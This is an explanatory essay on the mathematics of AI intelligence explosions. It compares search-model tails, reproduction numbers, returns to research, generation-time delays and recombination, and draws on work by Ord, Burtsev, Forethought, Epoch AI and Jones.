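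*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) explores how narrow the range is between exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite in finite time. If x grows at the rate x^((n+1)/n), it becomes infinite at time n. Increasing n brings the exponent closer to 1 and postpones the singularity, but never removes it. If x instead grows at the rate x(1 + ln x), it grows double exponentially and stays finite. If the factor (1 + ln x) is squared, x again becomes infinite in finite time. When x is cumulative search and the tail is exponential, double exponential growth in x means exponential growth in capability.

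The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred a rate proportional to x ln x, which gives double exponential growth, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Kurzweil also thought that double exponential growth was already visible in the long-run data on computing.

### What happens when improvements take time

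The equations above assume that every improvement speeds up the search immediately. In practice, someone first has to test a new algorithm, train a model with it and deploy the model. Ord calls the time needed to complete one feedback loop the generation time, and argues that infinite growth depends more on this time than on the size of the improvements.

Capability can become infinite by some date only if infinitely many generations fit in before it. If every generation takes a year, only five fit into five years. Each starts from a finite level and adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite at the end, however large the improvements are. The same is true if generations get shorter but never take less than, say, a day.

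*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* turns this into a theorem with two conditions. The generation times must have a finite sum, and the improvements must have an infinite one. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on satisfy the first condition because they sum to 2. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on fail it because their sum grows without limit, even though they also approach zero.

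Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. If the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current value, capability grows extremely fast but is finite at every date. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability, capability becomes infinite in finite time.

The twentyfold system satisfies both conditions in theory. But each unit of capability would need ten times as many draws as the one before, and the system would still have to gain its eleventh unit in less than nine hours and its twenty-first in about 30 seconds.

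Suppose the twentyfold system can put its discoveries to work only once a year. It starts at level 3, makes 9,000 draws in the first year and reaches level 4. The improved system makes 180,000 draws in the second year, and so on. Its gains over the first five years are 1, 1.28, 1.65, 2.14 and 2.78 units. Each year's gain is about 30 percent larger than the last, and capability grows by a little over 30 percent a year, whereas without the delay it would have become infinite after two years.

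The 30 percent figure comes from the ratio c/h = ln 20 / ln 10, or about 1.3. In the long run, each generation's gain is c/h times the previous one. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* proves an equivalent result for a model of software quality. In that model, any fixed delay prevents infinite growth in finite time, and the logarithm of quality is eventually multiplied by a constant factor over each period equal in length to the delay.

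A delay therefore produces the sustained but finite acceleration missing from the simple model, and progress can still be fast. If the twentyfold system could apply its discoveries every month, its gains would grow about 30 percent a month, or more than twentyfold a year. Even with yearly updates, it would need about 700 billion draws in the fifth year, up from 9,000 in the first, so computing power might limit it long before any mathematical limit did.

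Ord expects generation times to fall as AI takes over more of the work, and then to reach a floor. If each generation improves capability by a fixed percentage, growth is exponential at a human pace at first, super-exponential while generations get shorter, and then exponential at a much faster pace once generation times stop falling. Eventually growth levels off as the system runs out of possible improvements.

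The theorem is hard to dispute, but whether a floor exists is a judgment about technology. Some loops are already very short. An AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, while a better pretraining method takes months and a new generation of chipmaking equipment can take decades. Ord thinks the fast loops will soon run out of improvements if the slower parts don't change. That seems plausible for a system that only rewrites its own tools, but Ord doesn't estimate how far the generation time for training new models could fall.

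### Fast progress on both sides of the threshold

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, built a model around a similar comparison, between recursive gain and frontier hardening. Recursive gain is the proportional increase in research productivity from a small rise in capability, counting only the part that survives testing and reaches the next system. Frontier hardening is the proportional fall in productivity because further progress has become harder. Dividing the gain by the hardening gives a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If this number is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and if it is below 1, the effects die away.

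In the search model, recursive gain is s′/s and frontier hardening is h + h′/h, so a reproduction number above 1 is the same as the condition for acceleration derived above. With an exponential tail, the reproduction number is c/h. It is 0.3 for the system that doubles its search speed with each unit, 1 for the tenfold system and 1.3 for the twentyfold one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also finds a threshold of 1, for the percentage rise in the rate of discovery from a one percent rise in the level of technology.

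Burtsev's model also includes a delay. As research gets faster, the growth rate of a small improvement's effects approaches the logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by the delay. More researchers and computing power can bring a system closer to that limit, but only stronger feedback or a shorter development cycle can raise the limit.

Burtsev warns that rapid progress isn't enough to tell which side of the threshold a system is on. Suppose that, in the search model, computing power grows tenfold a year, which by itself adds one unit of capability a year. AI then begins to help, and each further unit multiplies search speed by nine. This is below the threshold of ten, but the extra speed brings the next unit sooner, which adds more speed. The rate of progress rises from 1 unit a year to about 7 after one year, 18 after two and 21 after three, then levels off at about 22.

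Feedback below the threshold multiplies the long-run rate of progress by 1/(1 − c/h). A system that doubles its search speed with each unit would progress 1.4 times as fast as without feedback, and one that quintuples it would progress 3.3 times as fast. The elevenfold system with fixed computing power is above the threshold, but it shortens its second step by only about a month. An observer who compared its first few years with those of the ninefold system would probably mistake the ninefold system for the explosive one.

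Burtsev's own scenarios show a similar pattern over longer periods. Without feedback, AI reaches a chosen threshold for human-level ability after 24 years and one for superintelligence after 96. With weak feedback, these times fall to about 21 and 74 years, although the reproduction number never rises above about 0.18. With the strongest feedback considered, they fall to 4.5 and 4.95 years. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different kinds of behavior, so these times are not forecasts.

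In all of these scenarios, the system ends up below the threshold because Burtsev assumes that the current approach to AI has a limit and that progress gets harder near it. A new approach could move the limit and start another period of acceleration. The search model can produce the same pattern without a limit on capability. With a normal tail, a system whose search speed rises by a fixed factor per unit eventually falls below the threshold, as the thousandfold system did. With an exponential tail and a constant c, the reproduction number never changes, so a system that starts above the threshold stays there.

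Whether acceleration can be sustained may also depend on how much laboratories share their discoveries. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own discoveries and each gain another 0.6 from the other's. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.2. In Burtsev's scenarios, a group of laboratories that share improvements widely goes from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for a more secretive group, even though the open group puts less effort into research.

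To find out which side of the threshold a system is on, researchers would have to measure, over several development cycles, how much each improvement speeds up the search and how much harder the next one is to find. Even good measurements would cover only the levels reached so far, and Ord points out that no finite stretch of data is enough to tell whether growth will become infinite, because that depends on how the feedback behaves at every higher level.

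Detecting acceleration could take a long time. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* calculates how many improvements an ideal observer would need to see to distinguish accelerating arrivals from a constant rate. The observer sees every improvement as it happens and already knows the starting rate and how much faster improvements would arrive under acceleration. With the paper's illustrative growth figures, and assuming 5 percent improvements and a 5 percent error rate, the formula gives about 45 improvements. In that model, they would take almost 10 months to arrive, and the explosion would come about 7 months later.

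## How do forecasting models use this, and does the measure of capability matter?

Algorithmic efficiency, A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a laboratory's A starts at 1 and doubles every year, it rises to 2, 4 and 8. The yearly gains are 1, 2 and 4, so progress accelerates in the weakest sense. But if the laboratory measures progress in doublings of A, it gains one unit every year and progress doesn't accelerate.

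Both counts are correct. The condition for acceleration applies to whatever scale is used to measure Z, so a forecaster has to choose a scale before asking whether the tail is light.

### Light on one scale, heavy on another

Let Z be the natural logarithm of A, and suppose that Z has an exponential tail, e^(−hZ). The chance that a draw beats an efficiency of A is then

e^(−h ln A) = A^(−h)

which is a heavy Pareto tail. Every algorithm is exactly as rare as before, and only the label for its quality has changed.

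If one unit of capability in the tenfold example is a doubling of efficiency, the laboratory's steady progress in ln A means that A doubles every year.

The table shows four tails on the two scales. The log-Pareto tail, which falls as a power of ln A, is the heaviest. Jones notes that it allows exponential growth even from a constant number of draws a year.

| Tail of A | Tail of ln A | Growth of A if search grows exponentially | Percentage gain in A from 1% more search |
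|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Roughly Gompertz | Straight line | Falls towards zero |
| Lognormal | Normal | Accelerates eventually, at a falling percentage rate | Falls slowly |
| Pareto | Exponential | Exponential | Constant |
| Log-Pareto | Pareto | Faster than exponential | Rises |

Every continuous distribution has an exponential tail on some scale. If we score each algorithm by −ln F̄, where F̄ is the probability that a random draw is better, the best of K draws scores about ln K, whatever the original distribution. The claim that good algorithms are exponentially rare therefore means little without a specified scale.

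### From Kortum's model to the forecasting equation

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) developed the search model that Jones later built on. He used it to address the puzzle of why the rate of patenting in the United States had stayed fairly flat while research employment and productivity had both grown, a pattern described in the working-paper version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*.

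Search from a Pareto tail can explain this. Improvements arrive at a rate equal to the growth rate of cumulative search, so a research workforce that grows by a steady percentage finds a steady number of improvements each year, however large it becomes. With a Pareto tail, each improvement is also typically the same percentage better than the technique it replaces, so the result is exponential growth.

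In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, a patent represents a draw that beats the best technique found so far, so patent counts could help test whether the tail is heavy or light. Jones calculates that with a Pareto tail, 40,000 valuable ideas in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985 could sustain constant exponential growth. With a light tail, new ideas bring smaller percentage improvements as productivity rises, so the number found each year must rise exponentially to keep growth constant. Jones finds that patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, and takes this as support for light tails combined with combinatorial search. This is weak evidence about algorithms because it concerns the whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, warn that changes in patent law can strongly affect patent counts for reasons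 largely unrelated to research.

The equation that most AI forecasts use follows from a Pareto tail in a few steps. Let the tail be A^(−β). Leaving out luck, A^(−β) = 1/K, so K = A^β. Differentiating with respect to time and rearranging gives

dA/dt = (1/β) × (dK/dt) × A^(1−β)

Here dK/dt is the search speed. Let E be research effort, such as the number of researchers. Doubling the number of researchers may less than double the number of useful draws because they duplicate one another's work, so let search speed be proportional to E^λ, where λ is usually between 0 and 1. Then, with θ a constant,

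dA/dt = θ × E^λ × A^(1−β)

Charles Jones introduced this equation in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies, and Erdil and colleagues call it the Jones law of motion. When β is positive, the same effort produces a smaller percentage gain as A rises. In the search model, β is the Pareto exponent of A and therefore the hazard rate of ln A.

The equation also fits other accounts of research, including one in which researchers find the easiest ideas first. If the equation matches the data, a forecaster learns how quickly difficulty rises, but not whether researchers are drawing ideas at random.

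### The return to research

Forecasters combine the two exponents into the return to research, r = λ/β. If effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, efficiency grows r times as fast as effort, so 1 percent more cumulative effort raises efficiency by about r percent. When λ is 1, so that researchers don't duplicate work, this holds for any path of effort, and r is the inverse of the hazard rate of ln A. When λ is below 1, the timing of effort also matters, because a small team working for a long time wastes less effort than a large team working briefly.

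Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that research effort rises in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is greater than β, meaning that r is greater than 1. This is the condition derived earlier for a self-improving system with an exponential tail. Each one-unit increase in ln A multiplies search speed by e^λ and the search needed by e^β, so r equals the reproduction number, c/h. As before, r = 1 gives steady progress in ln A, and any constant r above 1 gives infinite growth in finite time.

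Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the threshold with AI systems that write research papers. One system starts by writing one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two systems. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each needs only one and a half times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many fit into 8 months. The value of r is ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.63, in the first case and ln 2/ln 1.5, or about 1.7, in the second.

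Both cases assume stable recalcitrance, since each doubling multiplies the research needed by a constant factor. Anyone who forecasts with a constant r makes this assumption about log efficiency, and the size of r determines whether they expect an explosion or a fizzle.

Forethought gives several reasons for this assumption. A typical discovery improves software by some proportion, such as halving the compute needed, so a steady stream of discoveries would produce exponential growth. Fields with many independent problems whose difficulty varies by orders of magnitude also tend to yield logarithmic returns. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, and this pattern has lasted for decades for transistors and solar panels. Forethought grants that production is not the same as research, although research spending on those two technologies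 also grew exponentially.

Progress can slow when measured in ln A but accelerate when measured in A. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about thirtyfold in less than a year. A gains almost five times as much per day during the fifth doubling as during the first. When λ is 1, A gains more each year whenever r is above 1/2, but its percentage growth rate rises only when r is above 1. Two forecasters who agree that r is 0.7 could therefore disagree about whether progress is accelerating if one measures it in A and the other in ln A.

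### If the tail is light in efficiency itself

Suppose instead that A has an exponential tail. The best efficiency found then rises with ln K, and r, the percentage gain from 1 percent more search, is about 1/ln K. That makes r 0.14 after a thousand draws, 0.07 after a million and 0.04 after a trillion. Research effort that rises in proportion to A grows far too slowly to sustain progress. Search speed would have to grow exponentially with A just to keep A rising at a constant rate.

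The decline is milder if ln A has a normal tail. The return to research is then roughly proportional to 1/√(ln K), so going from a thousand draws to a trillion only halves it. Over the few orders of magnitude that a historical record might cover, this slow decline would be hard to distinguish from a constant r.

Forethought expects r to fall eventually, because there is presumably some limit to what software can achieve on a fixed amount of hardware, and r must be zero at that limit. Forethought sees no good reason for the limit to be only slightly above the level of the first systems that can automate AI research, since humans are simply the first animals intelligent enough to do science. We can't use the equation to find the limit, because it assumes a constant r and applies only to levels where that assumption holds.

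### Effort, experiments and networks of sectors

The threshold of 1 also depends on research effort rising in proportion to A. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* meets this condition by measuring A as the human-equivalent research hours that a given amount of computing power produces. With fixed computing power, doubling A then doubles research effort.

Most data on algorithmic progress measure quantities that do not directly determine how many copies of an AI researcher a laboratory can run. Epoch AI points out that its computer vision data measure the compute needed to train a system, and its reinforcement learning data measure the number of training examples. Forethought argues that laboratories can use more efficient training to build larger and more capable systems, and it counts an improvement in capability as a doubling if it raises AI's cognitive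 output as much as doubling efficiency would.

Epoch AI warns that its model overstates the case for explosive growth if experiments need a lot of computing power and software progress doesn't reduce that need much. If software progress reduces the computing power needed for thinking but not for experiments, so that effort rises only with the square root of A, the threshold for r is 2 instead of 1. If AI labor can't replace experiments at all, effort eventually stops rising and no constant r is high enough. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to estimate how easily one can replace the other, using data from four leading AI laboratories, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes their findings as inconclusive.

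Progress in other technologies can make up for a low return to software research. In 2026, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek modeled a network of sectors in which progress in one speeds up research in others. Suppose r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips, and AI systems do the research in both fields, with effort in each proportional to software efficiency times chip performance. When cumulative effort in each field doubles, software efficiency rises by a factor of 2^0.7 and chip performance by 2^0.5, so research effort rises by a factor of 2^1.2, or about 2.3. Because research effort grows faster than cumulative effort, progress accelerates, although neither field could sustain acceleration alone.

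In this simple case, progress accelerates if the returns add up to more than 1. For more complicated networks, Davidson and colleagues use a matrix, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains. Each entry is the percentage increase in one input's rate of accumulation when another input increases by 1 percent. Progress accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, roughly the overall strength of the network's feedback loops, is above 1.

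*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gives a similar condition for a whole economy. Growth is explosive if r + d is greater than 1, where d measures the returns to scale on inputs that the economy can accumulate, such as machines. If r is about 0.32, d only has to exceed 0.68. An economy can therefore grow explosively even if software has an r below 1 and ideas in every sector have stable recalcitrance.

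Some of these loops don't require better algorithms. For example, more capable AI can raise a company's revenue, which pays for more training compute, which makes the next AI more capable. But loops that run through revenue or the wider economy are likely to be slower than loops within software. This is one reason *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* focuses on software in its data analysis.

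Dependence between technologies can also hold progress back. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient multiplies overall efficiency by about 1.8, and making it a hundred times as efficient multiplies it by about 1.98. The gain can never reach a factor of two, even if the process AI is improving has a Pareto tail. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the temporary acceleration that can result a growth spurt.

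### Which scale matters?

When it is unclear whether A should be a given measure X, its logarithm or its exponential, Erdil and colleagues recommend the version that would eventually grow exponentially if research effort did. In computer chess, for example, Epoch AI converts a gain in Elo rating into the extra computing time that would produce the same gain.

The rule is sensible for fitting the Jones law of motion, but in the search model it amounts to choosing the scale on which the tail is Pareto. A constant r is then partly a result of that choice and not a discovery about research. The rule also allows several scales. Suppose that r is 0.6 for A, and a forecaster measures A² instead. Then r doubles to 1.2, because 1 percent more research raises A² by 1.2 percent. If research effort is still proportional to A, the threshold also doubles, from 1 to 2, because effort rises only with the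 square root of the new measure. The system therefore still fizzles, even though r is now above the old threshold.

The same is true of any smooth change of scale, even one that makes r vary. Stretching the scale changes the rise in search speed per unit of capability, s′/s, and the hazard rate, h, by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same:

(s′/s) / h = percentage rise in search speed from 1% more cumulative search

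Capability doesn't appear on the right-hand side. If search speed depends only on what the search has found, improvements arrive faster and faster when the right-hand side is above 1, and more and more slowly when it is below 1. How much we think each improvement adds to capability doesn't affect when the improvements arrive.

A forecaster therefore needs to know how better algorithms affect the speed of further search. Log efficiency is a convenient scale when progress mainly lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same hardware, because each added unit then multiplies search speed by a roughly fixed factor. It is less convenient when better systems have better ideas or can do work that no number of weaker copies could.

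The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the best score rose linearly by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The only acceleration here is the step from 6 to 14, since growth at 14 points a year is steady. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* measures capability as e^ECI, and on that scale the same growth is a 1.2-million-fold increase every year, though little should be read into that number.

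If capability is measured as e^ECI, a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by about 6.5 percent, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more training compute. If capability were measured as e^(ECI/6.5) instead, the same efficiency gain would raise it by 1 percent, but each percent of capability would raise research effort 6.5 times as much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that the overall strength of the loop is the same either way. An estimate of 6.5 means that the ECI rises by about 4.5 points each time efficiency doubles, so the ECI is close to a log-efficiency scale.

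The research organization METR developed the task time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. If the horizon rises from one hour to two, four and eight over equal periods, its growth accelerates when measured in hours but is steady when measured in doublings. Neither measure determines how much research speeds up. Going from one minute to two might hardly help a laboratory, while a later doubling that allowed a model to run whole experiments alone might help enormously. The horizon could even become infinite without an intelligence explosion, because a model that completed at least half the tasks of every length could still search at a limited speed.

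When compute is fixed, efficiency (A) can also rise without raising capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. Even if algorithms had a Pareto tail in A, their capability would have a maximum, and the feedback would stop there until the laboratory obtained more compute. Measurements of A from a period of rapidly growing compute may therefore not apply when compute is fixed.

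METR (2026), in a note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, says the most uncertain relationship in the model is how greater capability affects the rate of algorithmic progress. Only capabilities useful for AI research enter this feedback loop. AI systems might become much better at optimizing algorithms, where results are easy to check, without improving as much at work that is harder to check. Algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate while the capabilities that matter most to the wider economy did not, because each gain in efficiency would contribute less to them than the last.

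## What happens if discoveries or better judgement change what is searched?

The condition for acceleration assumes that every draw is independent and comes from one fixed distribution. But researchers usually modify the best existing system, reuse earlier discoveries, and learn from experience which ideas are worth trying. All three can make the next success easier to find than a fixed distribution implies, while running out of ideas would make it harder.

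### Building on the best algorithm so far

Suppose each draw is a modification of the current best algorithm, and every success adds to what is already there. Let p be the chance that a modification helps, and m the average gain when it does. Then

dZ/dt = s × p × m

If p and m don't change as capability rises, progress is proportional to search speed. Suppose a laboratory gains one unit in its first year and doubles its number of draws every year. Its yearly gains are 1, 2, 4 and 8 units. If the exponential tail were instead fixed and each unit required a tenfold increase in search, the yearly gains would approach 0.30 units.

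Exponential search is therefore enough for acceleration. A light tail does not prevent it, because only the average gain matters. In a self-improving system, progress accelerates if search speed rises with capability by any amount.

Searching around the current best can greatly reduce the number of draws needed. Suppose the quality of each modification is normally distributed around that of the current best, with a standard deviation of 1. Finding one that is at least 2 standard deviations better takes 44 draws on average. Five such steps take about 220 draws and end at least 10 standard deviations above the start. A search that drew every candidate from the original distribution would need about 10^23 draws to get that far.

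Helpful modifications probably become rarer as an algorithm improves. With an exponential tail, we can represent this by letting the whole distribution of candidates move up by a units whenever capability rises by one. The distribution is fixed if a is 0 and keeps pace with the best algorithm if a is 1. Each unit of capability then multiplies the search needed for the next by e^((1−a)h) instead of e^h.

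In the tenfold example, setting *a* to 1/2 reduces the multiplier from 10 to about 3.2. A laboratory whose search grows tenfold a year then gains two units every year instead of one, which is faster but still constant. Exponential growth in search brings acceleration only if *a* reaches 1, or at least keeps rising as capability does.

Partial progress of this kind matters more when the system improves its own search. When a is 1/2, capability accelerates if each unit of capability multiplies search speed by more than 3.2. Progress would then speed up for a system that quintuples its search speed with each unit, although it would slow down under a fixed distribution, and it would slow down in either case for a system that only doubles its search speed.

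### Ideas of random size

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* contains a model in which improvements build on one another. Each idea multiplies algorithmic efficiency, A, by 1 + H, where H is a random positive number. In this model, difficulty affects how often ideas arrive and leaves their size unchanged. They arrive at the rate

κ × A^(λ−β)

where κ is a constant, λ reflects the extra research effort that higher efficiency provides, and β reflects the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

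The paper proves that the threshold for infinite growth in finite time is still r = λ/β = 1 for any distribution of idea sizes, if the sizes are positive, independent of one another and follow the same distribution at every level of efficiency. An idea that makes A ten times as large multiplies the arrival rate by 10^(λ−β). Every idea therefore shortens the expected wait for the next one if λ is greater than β, and lengthens it if λ is smaller. When r is below 1, growth doesn't become infinite in finite time even if the average idea size is infinite, because a huge advance makes the next idea correspondingly slow to arrive.

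Size affects how predictable the date is. The table uses the paper's illustrative values, with r at about 1.39 and software initially improving at a rate of one doubling every 4.5 months.

| Each idea multiplies efficiency by | Average time to infinite growth (months) | Range with 90% probability (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 |
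| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 |

Search from a fixed Pareto tail is a special case of this model. Each new record multiplies A by a random factor with the same Pareto tail, however good the old record was. For ideas of this kind, the paper shows that the remaining time follows a gamma distribution. When r is 1.39, its average is about 3.6 times the expected wait for the next improvement, and its standard deviation is just over half that average. The threshold of 1, which was derived earlier by ignoring luck, is therefore exact.

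The theorem doesn't cover ideas that get smaller as efficiency rises, as they do when ln A has a normal tail.

### When discoveries become ingredients

Discoveries can also serve as material for later ones. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to developing new plant varieties by crossing existing ones. Each new idea can then be combined with others to produce more.

Suppose a laboratory starts with ten ideas and every pair produces a new one. The 45 pairs bring the stock to 55 ideas, which form 1,485 pairs. Combining the unused pairs brings the stock to 1,495 ideas, which form more than a million pairs. Suppose also that the laboratory could test every pair, and that each unit of capability took ten times as much search as the last. Its capability would reach 1.7 in the first round, 3.2 in the second, 6.0 in the third and 11.8 in the fourth. Capability would nearly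 double each round, but the fourth round would require more than 600 billion tests.

*Recombinant Growth* mainly argues that growth ultimately depends less on the supply of potential ideas than on the capacity to turn them into usable ones. Jones notes that, in that case, the number of possible combinations has almost no effect on the growth rate. In the search model, K counts only the combinations that someone has evaluated, so a laboratory that picks 9,000 combinations at random each year makes the same progress whether it has a million or a trillion to choose from.

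Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, added combinations to the growth model behind the Jones law of motion, with AI predicting which combinations have the most potential. Their equation has separate parameters for how much knowledge each researcher can reach, how quickly ideas get harder to find and how easily researchers form teams. The model can't show whether recombination leads to explosive growth because, as Jones points out, they ruled it out by assuming that the percentage gain in ideas from 1 percent more combinations eventually falls to zero.

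Recombination has a more important effect if new combinations inherit the quality of their parents. Plant breeders cross their best plants because the offspring tend to be better than average. If algorithms behaved similarly, every discovery would raise the average quality of later candidates, so a would be positive in the model above. But two training methods might both work well because they solve the same problem, in which case combining them would add little.

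Some evidence suggests that unfamiliar combinations are worse on average but more variable. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites research by Lee Fleming that found this pattern in inventions. For a searcher who keeps only the best result, the extra variability can outweigh the lower average. Suppose the quality of combinations is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for familiar ones, and a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2 for unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar combination is then about 17 times as likely to score above 3, and about 4,700 times as likely to score above 5.

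Bazzichi and colleagues modeled whether AI would lead companies to try such combinations. In the model, AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas, but it also helps competitors replace each successful product sooner, which reduces the reward for a risky breakthrough. Under some conditions, companies attempt more radical combinations as they begin to automate research, then turn to incremental ones when automation passes a certain point. Overall progress can still speed up because innovations arrive more often.

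The model concerns companies competing for temporary monopolies, and an AI laboratory might have other reasons to take risks. But the paper cites a study of scientific articles from 1980 to 2025 that found a similar narrowing. Natural scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6 percent. If AI produces many more draws but they resemble one another, counting them as independent would overstate how much search has grown.

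### What better taste can do

Research taste is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to try. One way to model better taste is to raise the average quality of the candidates. With a normal tail, raising the average by one standard deviation makes a result more than 3 standard deviations above the original average about 17 times as likely, and a result more than 5 above it about 110 times as likely. The same improvement in taste therefore multiplies the chance of a result by more when the threshold is higher.

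With an exponential tail, the multiplier is the same at every level. In the tenfold example, raising the average by one unit has the same effect as making ten times as many draws.

Under either tail, improving taste once brings only a one-time gain. If search is growing exponentially, raising the average by one unit eventually raises the best result by one unit, and progress then returns to its old pace. Taste can sustain acceleration only if it keeps improving quickly enough. If taste improves as capability rises, a measures by how much, and the same condition applies as before.

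*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models this kind of judgment when tests are expensive. A predictive model, which could be a scientist's intuition or an AI system, estimates each candidate's chance of success. The researcher tests the most promising candidate first and works down the list until one succeeds or the remaining chances are too low to justify the cost of another test.

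Suppose the ten best-ranked candidates each have an independent 5 percent chance of working. If we test them one at a time and stop at the first success, we have about a 40 percent chance of finding one that works and run about 8 tests on average. If a better predictor finds ten candidates with a 20 percent chance each, the chance of success rises to about 89 percent and the average number of tests falls to about 4.5.

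In Agrawal and colleagues' model, unlike Jones's combinatorial model, researchers don't have to evaluate every combination, but they still have to test the best-ranked ones. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better predictions may bring little benefit without substantial investment in testing capacity.

If one of N candidates is good, guidance can reduce the number of tests needed to find it by at most a factor of N, from N tests to one. In the tenfold example, a perfect filter that selects the best of 1,000 candidates for each test adds three units to capability, and one that selects from a million adds six. For the filter to add the same amount every year, the number of candidates per test has to grow exponentially, and for progress to accelerate, it has to grow even faster. This could still be practical if reading a proposal takes far fewer resources than training a model.

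Imperfect judgment saves much less. Suppose that predicted and actual quality are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. Out of 1,000 candidates, the one predicted to be best is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in actual quality, while the actual best is about 3.2 above it. With a million candidates, the one predicted to be best is only about 2.4 above the mean. At that point, making the predictions more accurate would help more than considering more candidates.

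Testing can improve the predictions. Agrawal and colleagues describe scientists testing candidates that are unlikely to succeed in order to learn about a poorly understood part of the search space. Even a failed draw can make later draws better, so a laboratory might improve its search for some time without finding a better algorithm.

How quickly results come back also matters. Running many tests at once saves time, but running them one after another lets the researcher stop after a success. Agrawal and colleagues find that faster tests help sequential searches more than parallel ones. When each test is a training run that takes months, a laboratory has little choice but to run many at once, and each run's results come too late to guide the others.

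### Ceilings and new approaches

Better judgement can speed up the search for good algorithms, but the search is still limited to the algorithms that exist. If an approach to AI allows only a trillion different algorithms, the best of them is probably around level 12 in the tenfold example. Capability then can't rise much above that level without a different approach, however fast the search becomes.

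*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* distinguishes several kinds of ceiling on progress. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and would find chaotic systems hard to predict. But progress could stop well below that level. The best possible neural network might use its computing power far less effectively than some other kind of system could, and the best silicon chip might be far below the physical limits of computing. Training data might also lack information that certain skills require. Two self-improving systems could therefore level off at very different levels of ability.

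Progress can accelerate for a long time even if it has a ceiling. In logistic growth, the standard model of exponential growth that levels off, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling a system has reached. At half the ceiling, the rate is half its original value. Yearly gains keep rising until that halfway point, so a system that starts at a thousandth of its ceiling accelerates for about nine doublings.

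A new approach can replace one ceiling with a higher one, but that alone doesn't change the condition for acceleration. If researchers always draw approaches at random from the same distribution, the algorithms from all the approaches combined also follow one fixed distribution. If that distribution has a light tail, exponentially growing search can't sustain ever-larger gains. The result changes if work on one approach makes better ones easier to find, or if more capable systems are better at inventing them.

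### The case for compounding returns

Skeptics such as Benthall argue that the easiest discoveries come first. Yudkowsky illustrates this position with a scenario in which engineers build an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. The AI does much less interesting work than the real von Neumann did because earlier scientists have made the easy discoveries. Millions of copies achieve only logarithmically more than one, and building them isn't worth the cost.

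Yudkowsky, by contrast, expects an AI's growth to be much steeper than humanity's. Human progress compounded because people used the gains from agriculture, science and computers to make further discoveries, but they couldn't use those gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could put its gains into more hardware, faster processing and better algorithms.

He applies the same reasoning to computer chips. If researchers whose brains run at a constant speed can keep doubling the speed of computers, researchers who run on those computers should do it faster and faster. A smooth rise in difficulty steep enough to prevent this would also have prevented the exponential progress that humans achieved. So the acceleration would fail only if chips became much harder to improve at exactly the moment when AI took over the research.

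The semiconductor record gives this argument some support. Transistor counts rose roughly three million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, which implies a return to research of about 5. But more transistors don't necessarily make a researcher think faster, and Yudkowsky himself notes that the speed of individual processors stopped following its old trend in 2004. Chip research also depends on factories and physical experiments, so high returns there don't establish high returns to research on algorithms.

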